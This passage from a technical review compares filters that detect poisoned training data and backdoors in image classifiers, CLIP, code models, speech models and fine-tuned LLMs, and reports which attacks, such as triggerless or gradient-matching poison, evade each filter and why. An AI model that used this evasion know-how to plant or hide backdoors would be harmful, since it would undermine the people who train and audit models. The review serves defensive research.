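The fifth step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for clean data. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one cluster and see how the new network classified the removed images. Let l be the number of these images assigned to their given label, and p the number assigned to the most common other class. A ratio l/p below 1 suggests poison. Across ten classes, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Measuring how well two clusters fitted the data was less reliable, because the scores for poisoned and clean classes overlapped slightly.

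A small poisoned fraction makes the fourth step harder. If poison makes up a share ε of a class and lies Δ from the clean mean, giving it its own cluster reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centre by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Cutting a Gaussian cloud of clean points in half along its widest direction, where the variance is σ², reduces it by about 0.64σ². The poison therefore gets its own cluster only if, roughly,

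$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2>0.64\,\sigma^2 .$$

At 10% poison, Δ must exceed 2.7σ, but at 1% it must exceed 8σ. (Independent component analysis rescales the data, which changes these figures but not the trend.)

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues apply a spectral filter once to each class instead of clustering it. They score each image by how far its embedding lies from the class mean along the top eigenvector.

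The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many images from each class, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrains the network from scratch. Tran and colleagues used embeddings from the second-to-last block of a standard image network because removal worked best on average with that block.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 used a single pixel, a small X or a small L as the trigger. Each added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The table shows some of the attacks with 250 images.

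| Share of triggered test images misclassified before filtering | Poisoned images left after filtering | Share misclassified after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| 97.9% | 0 | 0.0% |
| 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

The filter missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the backdoor less well, as one would expect if training amplifies the trigger. Retraining removed the backdoor in every case because the filter left too few poisoned images to plant it again. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92% to 93%.

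Distance alone was less useful, even in the embedding. Poisoned and clean embedding vectors differed somewhat in length, but their lengths overlapped substantially, so a length cut-off would have missed much of the poison. This supports the view that defenders should look for a shared direction.

Theory gives only limited support to the method. Tran and colleagues prove that the top eigenvector separates nearly all the poison from the clean data if

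$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where σ² bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. For 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, the means must be about 8σ apart. The version for finite samples requires on the order of (d log n)/ε images per class, which is roughly 400,000 for embeddings of 4,096 numbers. The filter worked with about 5,500, so these attacks were much easier to detect than the worst case.

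### SPECTRE

Spectral signatures did much worse in tests by Hayase and colleagues, who added a single-pixel trigger to images of trucks and labelled them as deer. With 500 poisoned images, the filter reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.4%. With 250, the success rate barely changed, at 88%. With 125, filtering raised it from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean images and left the poison. K-means clustering failed with all three amounts of poison, even though the researchers specified which cluster to remove images from. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) likewise reports that the embeddings of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images do not separate well when the trigger is a single pixel.

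Hayase and colleagues trace the failure to natural variation. Pictures of deer differ from one another far more in some directions of the embedding than in others, and the poison often lies along a direction in which they differ little. The top eigenvector then points along the natural variation. SPECTRE corrects for this in three stages:

1. Project the class's embeddings from 4,096 dimensions onto their top k principal directions.
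2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust method, then rescale the data so that the clean variance is about 1 in every direction. This rescaling is called whitening.
3. Score each point by quantum entropy scoring and remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images.

If the poison is displaced by Δ in a direction where the clean standard deviation is s, whitening changes the displacement to Δ/s, so a shift that looks small compared with the natural variation can become the largest in the data.

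The covariance estimate has to be robust because an ordinary one includes the poison. Whitening with the ordinary covariance gives every direction a variance of exactly 1, including the attacker's, so a spectral filter has no direction of inflated variance to find. The next table shows how many poisoned images each version removed. All three versions use the same scoring rule and method to choose k.

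| Attack | Poisoned images | Removed without whitening | Removed with ordinary whitening | Removed with robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three different pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Faint stripes | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Correct labels, altered images | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

In the attack with three pixels, the attacker splits the poisoned images into three groups, gives each group a different pixel, and shows all three at test time. The poisoned images therefore share no single direction. In the last attack, the attacker makes genuine deer pictures harder to recognise, so the network learns to rely on small patches in the corners. SPECTRE found this poison even though the labels were correct, so mislabelling cannot be the only thing that separates poisoned images from clean ones.

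Plain distance also works well once the data are whitened. The table compares how much poison remains after filtering by distance from the estimated mean (quantum entropy scoring with α = 0), by the top eigenvector alone, and by quantum entropy scoring with SPECTRE's usual α = 4.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by distance | Left by top eigenvector | Left by SPECTRE's setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
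| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| Two different pixels | 250 | 69 | 97 | 30 |
| Three different pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Filtering by distance worked better than filtering by the top eigenvector in two of the three cases. With a suitable rescaling, a distance-based filter can be competitive with a spectral one, which complicates the view that distance is the wrong quantity to test.

The number of dimensions, k, still mattered. When Hayase and colleagues fixed k at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average across attacks but none in the worst case. With k at 100, it removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case. Against a weak attack with 31 poisoned images, SPECTRE needed at least 85 dimensions, because the poison did not appear in the leading ones. Against another attack, with 500 poisoned images, it needed to use at most 55, because the later dimensions contained extreme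 clean points that spoiled the covariance estimate. SPECTRE tries many values of k and keeps the one with the highest average score after whitening, which removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case.

The difficulty is partly a shortage of images. By the d²/ε² formula given earlier, a robust covariance estimate for 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison needs nearly seven billion points, but each class had only 5,000 images. Even with k = 20 dimensions, the formula gives 160,000 points, so SPECTRE's success was shown by experiment and is not guaranteed by the theory.

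The success did not extend to every attack. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on distilled data, in which a small set of synthetic images replaces a large training set. SPECTRE separated the poison on photographs of house numbers but not on CIFAR-10. On a third image collection, STL10, its accuracy never exceeded 50%, even though the researchers specified which class to inspect.

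### Deep k-NN

Backdoor defences look for a group of poisoned images. Peri and colleagues instead compare each image's label with those of its neighbours, measuring plain Euclidean distance in the network's next-to-last layer without any reduction. Their first test used feature collision, an attack that starts from a picture of a frog, x_b, and finds a new image x that minimises

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|_2^2 ,$$

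where φ is the embedding and x_t is the photograph of an airplane that the attacker wants the network to misclassify. The second term keeps the new image looking like the frog, while the first moves its embedding towards the airplane. The poisoned frog then has airplanes for neighbours, which is exactly what the filter checks.

The researchers made 16 sets of 50 poisoned images for CIFAR-10. With k = 5,000, the number of images in each class, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. A centroid filter on the same embeddings removed 395 of the poisoned images. It discarded only 1% of each class, or about 50 images, so roughly half of the images it removed from the poisoned class were poisoned.

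In the second test, the attacker hid five poisoned images, whose embeddings surrounded the target's, among 500 images that the defender used to continue training an existing network. Deep k-NN removed all 510 poisoned images across 102 trials, along with 4.3% of the clean data. The centroid filter missed only one poisoned image but removed 9.1% of the clean data.

Distances worked well on unreduced embeddings, but the defender had computed those embeddings with a network trained only on clean images. The Dogfish features, for which Steinhardt and colleagues certified a limit on damage, had the same advantage. Both attacks also relied on placing poison among images of another class in the embedding, and Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be less effective against attacks that do not. In a further test, with poisoned pictures of ships placed around a picture of a frog, the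 filter became less reliable when the frog class had fewer than 70% as many images as each other class, because too few frogs were left to outvote the ships. Duplicating the images in the smaller class solved that problem.

### Poison with ordinary features

In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker to evade activation clustering, since the attacker does not control how the defender trains the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) then described an attack whose training images show no visible trigger. Each test used 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and the spectral signatures filter flagged about 135. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, although flagging the same number at random would have found about 17. In those cases, the poisoned images were evidently less extreme than the clean ones along the direction that the filter measured.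 For one pair, the filter found almost half of the poisoned images.

Defences such as activation clustering assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups in the embedding, an assumption called latent separability. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can design a backdoor to avoid this separation. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) reports that poisoned digits stay mixed with clean ones under spectral signature analysis when a generator produces the trigger for each image. Its models are experimental quantum networks, so the result may not apply to ordinary image classifiers.

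The *Witches' Brew* attack avoids separating the poison from clean images in the embedding, although it isn't designed to. It works instead on the gradients, which determine how each image changes the network's weights during training. The attack alters the poisoned images slightly so that their average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the target image with the attacker's chosen label. Training on the poison then changes the network much as training on the mislabelled target would.

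In the filtering test mentioned at the start, the attacker altered 2,000 of the 5,000 images in one CIFAR-10 class. Removing a tenth of that class caught 248 poisoned images, compared with 200 expected by chance, and removing a fifth caught 467, compared with 400. These differences are too large to be luck, but they don't help the defender, because removing a tenth still left 1,752 poisoned images and the same kind of attack succeeded 90% of the time with only 500.

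### EPIC and isolated gradients

A defence can look for this poison in the gradients, where the attack operates. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that only some of the altered images make the attack succeed. Of 500 images poisoned by the *Witches' Brew* method, about 40 were enough to cause the misclassification, and the other 460 had no effect without them. Most poisoned images can't match the target's gradient closely because the attack must limit visible changes.

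Yang and colleagues argue that these effective images become isolated during training. Their gradients move away from those of their own class towards the target's. Since each starts from a different photograph, each follows a different path, and for a while it has no close neighbours. Their defence, EPIC, exploits this:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes through the data.
2. Compute a gradient g_i for each image, using only the last layer to save time.
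3. In each class, choose a set S of medoids, which are actual images picked to represent the rest. The set should minimise
$$\sum_i\min_{j\in S}\|g_i-g_j\|_2 .$$
   Altogether, 10% to 30% of the images become medoids.
4. Assign every image to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid that attracts no other image.
5. Continue training, and repeat from step 2 every few passes.

EPIC is thus a distance-based filter, and the distances it measures have few dimensions. With the usual loss function for classification, the gradient with respect to the last layer's input is

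$$g=W^{\top}(p-y),$$

where W is the layer's weight matrix, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The entries of p − y add up to zero, so with ten classes the gradients vary in at most nine directions, however many features the embedding has.

Yang and colleagues compared the defences on 100 CIFAR-10 data sets in which the *Witches' Brew* method had altered 1% of the images. An attack succeeds if the network gives the target image the label the attacker chose.

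| Defence | Attack success, 40 passes | Accuracy, 40 passes | Attack success, 200 passes | Accuracy, 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.1% |

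Deep k-NN hardly helped, although it had been almost perfect against feature collision. Spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 10% in the longer training runs, a better result than the outlier test in *Witches' Brew* would suggest. Removing images at random would probably not have had this effect. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the attack still succeeded in all five trials after the defender discarded a random half of the training data.

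EPIC was the most effective of these defences, though it reduced accuracy by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points. It was weaker against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack that also matches gradients, where it cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 12% and lowered accuracy from 94% to 88%. When the defender retrained only the last layer of an existing network, EPIC cut another attack's success rate from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy.

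None of these attacks was designed to evade EPIC. Yang and colleagues expect that an attacker would find it difficult to make the effective images cluster, as evasion would require, because each image follows its own path. In their tests, the attacker could only make slight changes to existing images. An attacker who can add images might find clustering easier, since a near-copy of an effective image should have nearly the same gradient. One of the two could then become a medoid with the other in its cluster, so EPIC would keep both. Clumped poison exploits the same weakness in other nearest-neighbour filters.

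### High dimension or real overlap

A filter could fail on embeddings because irrelevant dimensions obscure a real difference between clean and poisoned images, or because the two differ little. Reducing the dimension can help only in the first case. Let T be the total variation distance between clean and poisoned embeddings, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of falling in the same region. A filter that removes a fraction a of clean images can remove at most a fraction a + T of the poison. Reducing the dimension cannot increase T, because every region of the reduced space corresponds to a region of the original one.

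In the filtering test in *Witches' Brew*, the filter removed 12.4% of the poison and 8.4% of the clean images in the class. T is therefore at least 0.04 but could be much larger, so the test does not show which case applies. In the displaced-point example with 10,000 features, the centroid filter did about as badly, even though measuring along the right direction would have revealed nearly all the poison.

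For the backdoors that Hayase and colleagues tested, SPECTRE found nearly all the poison in the same embeddings in which spectral signatures and clustering had failed, so overlap between poisoned and clean images was clearly not the problem. High dimension does not fully explain those failures either, since the version without whitening also operated in a reduced space and removed almost nothing in several tests. That version mainly lacked a good estimate of how clean images vary. Dimension contributed indirectly, because such an estimate needs far more images when there are more directions to cover.

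Gradient matching is harder to classify. EPIC's results suggest that the few effective images differ from clean ones at some point in training, at least in their gradients. The other poisoned images may overlap clean data almost completely, but they do no harm on their own, so a defender can leave them in. Overlap in one embedding also doesn't make the poison undetectable in principle, because the embedding can discard the small changes that the attacker made to the pixels.

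Researchers could measure the overlap more directly by training a classifier on embeddings labelled as poisoned or clean, then testing whether it recognises new poison from the same attack. The test needs new poison because, with 4,096 features, a flat boundary can separate almost any division of up to about 8,000 points into two groups, so success on the original 5,000 or so images would not show that the features distinguish poison from clean data. If the classifier failed on new poison even after training on plenty of examples, a better distance or a smaller k would be unlikely to make the filter work, and the defender would need a different layer, a different network or the gradients.

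## Do the embeddings of language and multimodal models separate the poison?

An image classifier learns from labels, so a trigger that predicts a label is likely to affect the classifier's embeddings. Many newer models learn from captions, code or speech, often without classes that a filter could inspect one at a time. Very simple distance measures have found the poison in the embeddings of some of these models, but more elaborate methods have missed most of it in others.

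### Images with captions

CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions. One network computes an embedding of the image and another an embedding of the caption, and training pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small patch to some images and giving them captions about bananas, for example. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) did this with 2.3 million captioned images from the web. Poisoning 0.01% of them, or about 230, made the backdoor work every time.

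They trained CLIP on the poisoned data and used the same model to compute the embeddings. The embeddings had 1,024 dimensions when the image encoder was a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and 512 when it was a ViT (a transformer). They compared each image with a random batch of 2,048 and scored it with general-purpose outlier detectors: the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour, isolation forest, a simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), and DAO, which corrects SLOF for differences in intrinsic dimension. For comparison, they also ran two backdoor detectors designed for classifiers and one designed for CLIP.

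The table shows the percentage chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one. A value of 50 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the result for the best of the three dedicated detectors.

| Image network | Attack | Poisoned fraction | Neighbour distance | Isolation forest | SLOF | DAO | Best dedicated detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch | 0.01% | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
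| ResNet-50 | Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 96.8 | 94.0 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 98.5 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.8 | 95.3 |
| ViT | Patch | 0.1% | 98.5 | 88.4 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 85.9 |
| ViT | Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 69.2 | 54.7 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 57.8 |
| ViT | Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 78.3 | 73.1 | 86.2 | 86.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT | Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 99.7 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 96.4 |

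With ResNet-50, neighbour distance scored at least 96.8 against all ten attacks that Huang and colleagues tried, and it beat every dedicated detector on nine of them. This is a counterexample to the claim that distance fails in high dimension. Results were weaker with the ViT, whose embeddings are half as long, but the length may not be the reason, because the two networks differ in many other ways and some of the attacks hardly worked on the ViT.

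Even detectors that score well flag many clean images when poison is so rare. To catch 95% of the patched images with ResNet-50, SLOF had to flag 0.25% of the clean ones, or about 5,750 clean images for some 220 poisoned ones. A defender with 2.3 million images can spare that many. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and retrained the model. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and the rates of most other attacks fell below 1%. The model's accuracy barely changed, partly because many of the discarded images were junk, such as notices that a picture was no longer available.

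The filter also found a backdoor that nobody had planted. Nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake appeared 798 times with the same caption. A trigger that Huang and colleagues reconstructed from these pictures made their model give that caption to 92% of unrelated test images.

### Why a small batch helps

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to the rarity of the poison. The trigger is a strong signal, so training moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones. In a small random batch, a poisoned image has few or no other poisoned images nearby, so its 16th nearest neighbour is a distant clean image.

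This also protects the filter from clumped poison. One of the ten attacks paired a single image with many different captions, so all the poisoned images had the same embedding. In the full data set, each would have had more than 200 neighbours at distance zero and passed the filter easily. A batch of 2,048 contains 0.2 of these copies on average, and neighbour distance scored almost 100 with ResNet-50. In general, if a batch of B images contains a poisoned fraction ε, the defender needs roughly

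$$k>\varepsilon B .$$

Peri and colleagues' rule for choosing k rests on the same idea, but here the defender can satisfy it by making B smaller.

Sampling also removes close neighbours of clean images, but this matters less when the intrinsic dimension is high. Sampling 2,048 of 2.3 million images reduces the density of the data by a factor of about 1,100. If the images were spread evenly over a two-dimensional surface, this would increase the typical distance to the 16th neighbour by a factor of 34, compared with only 1.4 over a 20-dimensional surface.

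Rarity is only part of the explanation. With 5% poison, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, more than enough for each to have 16 poisoned neighbours, yet neighbour distance still scored 100 against the patch attack, so the poisoned images must have been farther from one another than clean images were. At 10% poison, the score fell to 95 for neighbour distance and 63 for SLOF, but raising k to 256 brought both back to about 100.

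The same experiment supports the idea that LID is high for isolated poison and low for poison with poisoned neighbours. When Huang and colleagues used LID itself as the outlier measure, it scored 99 with 0.01% poison, 70 with 0.1% and 0.3 with 1%. The score of 0.3 means that almost every poisoned image had a lower LID than almost every clean one.

Huang and colleagues tested one adaptive attack, using the patch trigger. They let the attacker change CLIP's training so that it also reduced the SLOF scores of the poisoned images. The detectors did slightly better than before, which Huang and colleagues suggest is because the attacker could not prepare for every random batch. But an attacker who can only poison data cannot change the training, and would more likely try varied triggers and captions. Li and colleagues' tests of *TraceGuard* are also a reason for caution, since a filter based on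 local density missed most of the poison in their image-text data.

### Vulnerable code without a trigger

A backdoor trigger gives poisoned examples something in common. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested poison that has no trigger. Each training example pairs a description of a task with Python code that performs it. The attacker leaves the description alone and replaces the safe code with code that does the same job but contains one of many kinds of security flaw.

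Improta fine-tuned CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5 on 1,200 examples, of which 5% to 20% were poisoned, and took the embeddings from the fine-tuned models. Improta does not report the length of the embeddings. The attacker did not adapt the poison to any filter.

The spectral signatures filter did best on CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned. Half of the examples it flagged were poisoned, but it found only a quarter of the poisoned examples, for an F1 score of 0.34. On CodeBERT, only 3% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, whereas random flagging would have given 20%. The poisoned examples were evidently less extreme than the clean ones in the directions the filter measured.

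Activation clustering reached an F1 score of 0.40 at best, also with 20% poison. Flagging every training example as poison would have scored 0.33. On clean data, the method wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of the examples, depending on the model and the clustering method.

Semgrep, a program that has the advantage of searching code for known kinds of security flaw, did detect much of the poison. At the highest poisoning rate, it found 149 of the 240 poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 38 of the 960 clean ones. The data therefore contained a difference between safe and vulnerable code, but that difference had little effect on the embeddings compared with everything else that varies between programs. The models may also not have learned the attack well, since Improta measured the general quality of the code they wrote and not how often it was vulnerable. If the models had not learned to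 treat poisoned examples differently, there would be no reason to expect their embeddings to separate them.

### Two clusters or four

An embedding can also contain the trigger without the trigger being its most prominent feature. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied speech language models, which answer questions about a recording. They added a typewriter click to 5% or 7.5% of the recordings and changed the correct answer for one of four tasks: transcribing the words, or naming the speaker's emotion, gender or age. With their main speech encoder, WavLM, the attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time.

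They then fine-tuned WavLM on the poisoned recordings, reduced its 1,024-dimensional embeddings to 20 dimensions by principal component analysis and ran k-means, as in activation clustering. With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks, and in three of them it separated men from women instead. With four clusters, one cluster isolated the poison in every task.

The embeddings were the same in both cases, and so was the number of dimensions, so high dimension cannot explain the failure. The likely reason is that gender gave k-means a better split than the click did. If half the speakers are men and half are women, and their average embeddings are G apart, separating them reduces the mean squared distance to the cluster centres by G²/4. By the same reasoning as for activation clustering on images, a share ε of poison displaced by Δ gets one of the two clusters only if, roughly,

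$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2>\frac{G^2}{4}.$$

In the transcription test, 500 of the 10,500 recordings were poisoned, so the click would have had to move the embedding more than twice as far as the difference between men's and women's voices does.

Using more clusters only partly solves the problem. Fortier and colleagues found the right number by trial and error, which requires knowing where the poison is. A defender would also have to decide which of the four clusters to delete. In the emotion task, people saying "It's eleven o'clock" made up 84% of one cluster, a distinctive but harmless group. The attack was also simple and made no attempt to evade the filter.

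### A gap on a map

In all of these studies, the defender first had to train a model on the suspect data. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, instead used ImageBind, an existing model that had not been trained on the poison. They wanted to check large image collections that software has assembled from the web, before anyone trains on them. ImageBind puts images, text, sound and other kinds of data into one shared embedding space. Gupta and Passerone don't state how many dimensions the embeddings had.

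Part of Gupta and Passerone's evidence is a set of t-SNE maps on which normal and altered images form separate groups. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE can draw clear gaps between groups that barely differ. They also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.12 for one map, but this measures how badly the map reproduces the affinities between points in the original embedding, not how far apart the normal and altered images are.

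Their classifiers provide better evidence. They took 500 normal and 500 altered images, trained several standard classifiers on the embeddings of a labelled portion, and tested them on the rest. A support vector machine made no errors after training on 100 images. A vote among the five nearest neighbours was 97% accurate with the same training set and 100% accurate with a larger one. Distances between complete embeddings thus distinguished altered images from normal ones well, but the defender needed labelled examples of the attack.

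The altered images were also a special kind of poison, because Gupta and Passerone made them with a method for fooling an already trained classifier. It changes each image to increase the classifier's error as much as possible. They showed that an existing classifier misread the images, but not that training on them would harm a new one. The detectors did worse on images made with a second method, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Gupta and Passerone did not test images designed so that ImageBind would embed them normally.

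### Filtering text

Cui and colleagues introduced CUBE, a well-known early filter for text classifiers, in 2022. It reduces the embeddings with UMAP and then clusters them by density. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes CUBE as treating the outliers as poison and removing them. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports a later test on film-review sentences, in which 0.3% of the data was mislabelled poison. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only 2 to 6 percentage points, in one case from 95.6% to 92.2%.

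More recent work deals with fine-tuning data for large language models, where the output is free text and there may be no classes. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look at the responses in the training data instead of the prompts. The attacker has to teach the model a particular output, so the poisoned responses tend to resemble one another however well the trigger is hidden. In the paper's example, the poisoned translations end with "Get out of my way!"

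Their filter, RFTC, has two stages:

1. A small reference model answers each prompt. If any sentence of the response in the training data has too little wording in common with the reference answer, the example is suspicious.
2. The filter turns each suspicious response into a TF-IDF vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary and gives most weight to words that are frequent in that response but rare elsewhere. It clusters these vectors with k-means, keeps the loosest cluster as clean and deletes the others.

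TF-IDF vectors are not learned embeddings, so no model needs to train on the poison first. They are also very long, but this does little harm. Suppose that every vector has length 1, as is usual, and that a shared phrase accounts for a share s of the squared length of two responses with no other words in common. The squared distance between them is then

$$2-2s .$$

Two responses with no words in common are at squared distance 2. Vocabulary size does not affect the distance between two responses, because words that neither contains add nothing to it.

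RFTC removed between 96% and almost 100% of the poison, and practically no clean examples, from two translation data sets and one question-answering data set with 1% to 5% poison. Llama-2-7B never produced the malicious output after fine-tuning on the remaining data. The attacks used rare words, pairs of interjections or an unusual sentence structure as triggers, but none varied the malicious output to evade the filter.

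The first stage was needed when poison was rare. In a sample of 10,000 translations with 5% poison, clustering alone caught about 98% of the poison and flagged no clean examples. With 1% poison, it wrongly flagged between 23% and 44% of the clean examples. Clustering works only when there is enough poison to form its own group, whereas neighbour distance in CLIP's embeddings worked well because poison was so rare. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore has reason to try both methods.

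Other defences for language models use gradients. Chen and colleagues also tested GraCeFul, which clusters the gradients of the model's output layer into two groups and deletes the smaller one. On the translation samples, it removed between 34% and 100% of the poison. It was least reliable against attacks that used several triggers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its assumption that there is only one. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly the strength of each example's gradient is spread over different directions, and removes examples for which the spread is unusually even. It does not compare examples with one another, so it does not depend on whether distances work in high dimension.

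A defender who has already seen the backdoor work has an easier task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that takes a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour and finds the training examples responsible. Among 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned, it ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. Because the method needs such a prompt, it cannot screen a data set for an attack that nobody has noticed.

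Instruction data can also contain poison without a trigger. In Sun, Suri and colleagues' *PoisonForge* (2026), the attacker makes a model mention a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem. With ten poisoned examples added to 1,000 clean ones, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models in each model's worst-case setting. *PoisonForge* leaves tests of defences to future work.

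Anyone who uses this benchmark to test a filter will have to change it first. The clean training data contain no examples of the target task, so a filter could find all the poison by picking out the ten poems from examples of other tasks. Real data would probably also contain clean poems.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), a follow-up study, examines the finished model rather than its training data. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original on 141 tasks, picks the three on which their predictions differ most, and searches the responses for a recurring phrase. Using the models' internal activations to locate the poisoned task worked no better than using their outputs.

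### What the embedding represents

These filters worked well when the poisoned examples shared a distinctive feature and the embedding gave that feature enough weight. The embedding's number of dimensions doesn't predict which filters worked. CLIP's embeddings represented the trigger strongly, and TF-IDF vectors represent a repeated phrase directly. In the speech model's embeddings, the click was present but had less weight than the speaker's gender. The vulnerable programs had no single feature in common, and the code models' embeddings barely represented the flaws.

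This pattern comes from comparing studies that differ in almost everything, including the model, the data and the attack. None of them changed the embedding length alone. Huang and colleagues could test its effect by giving ResNet-50 a final layer that outputs 128, 512, 1,024 or 4,096 numbers and training each version on the same poisoned images. They would need to report the intrinsic dimension of the clean embeddings and the attack's success rate for each version, since either could change with the length and affect detection. They estimate that training one model takes about 100 GPU-hours, so the four versions would take about 400 for each attack.
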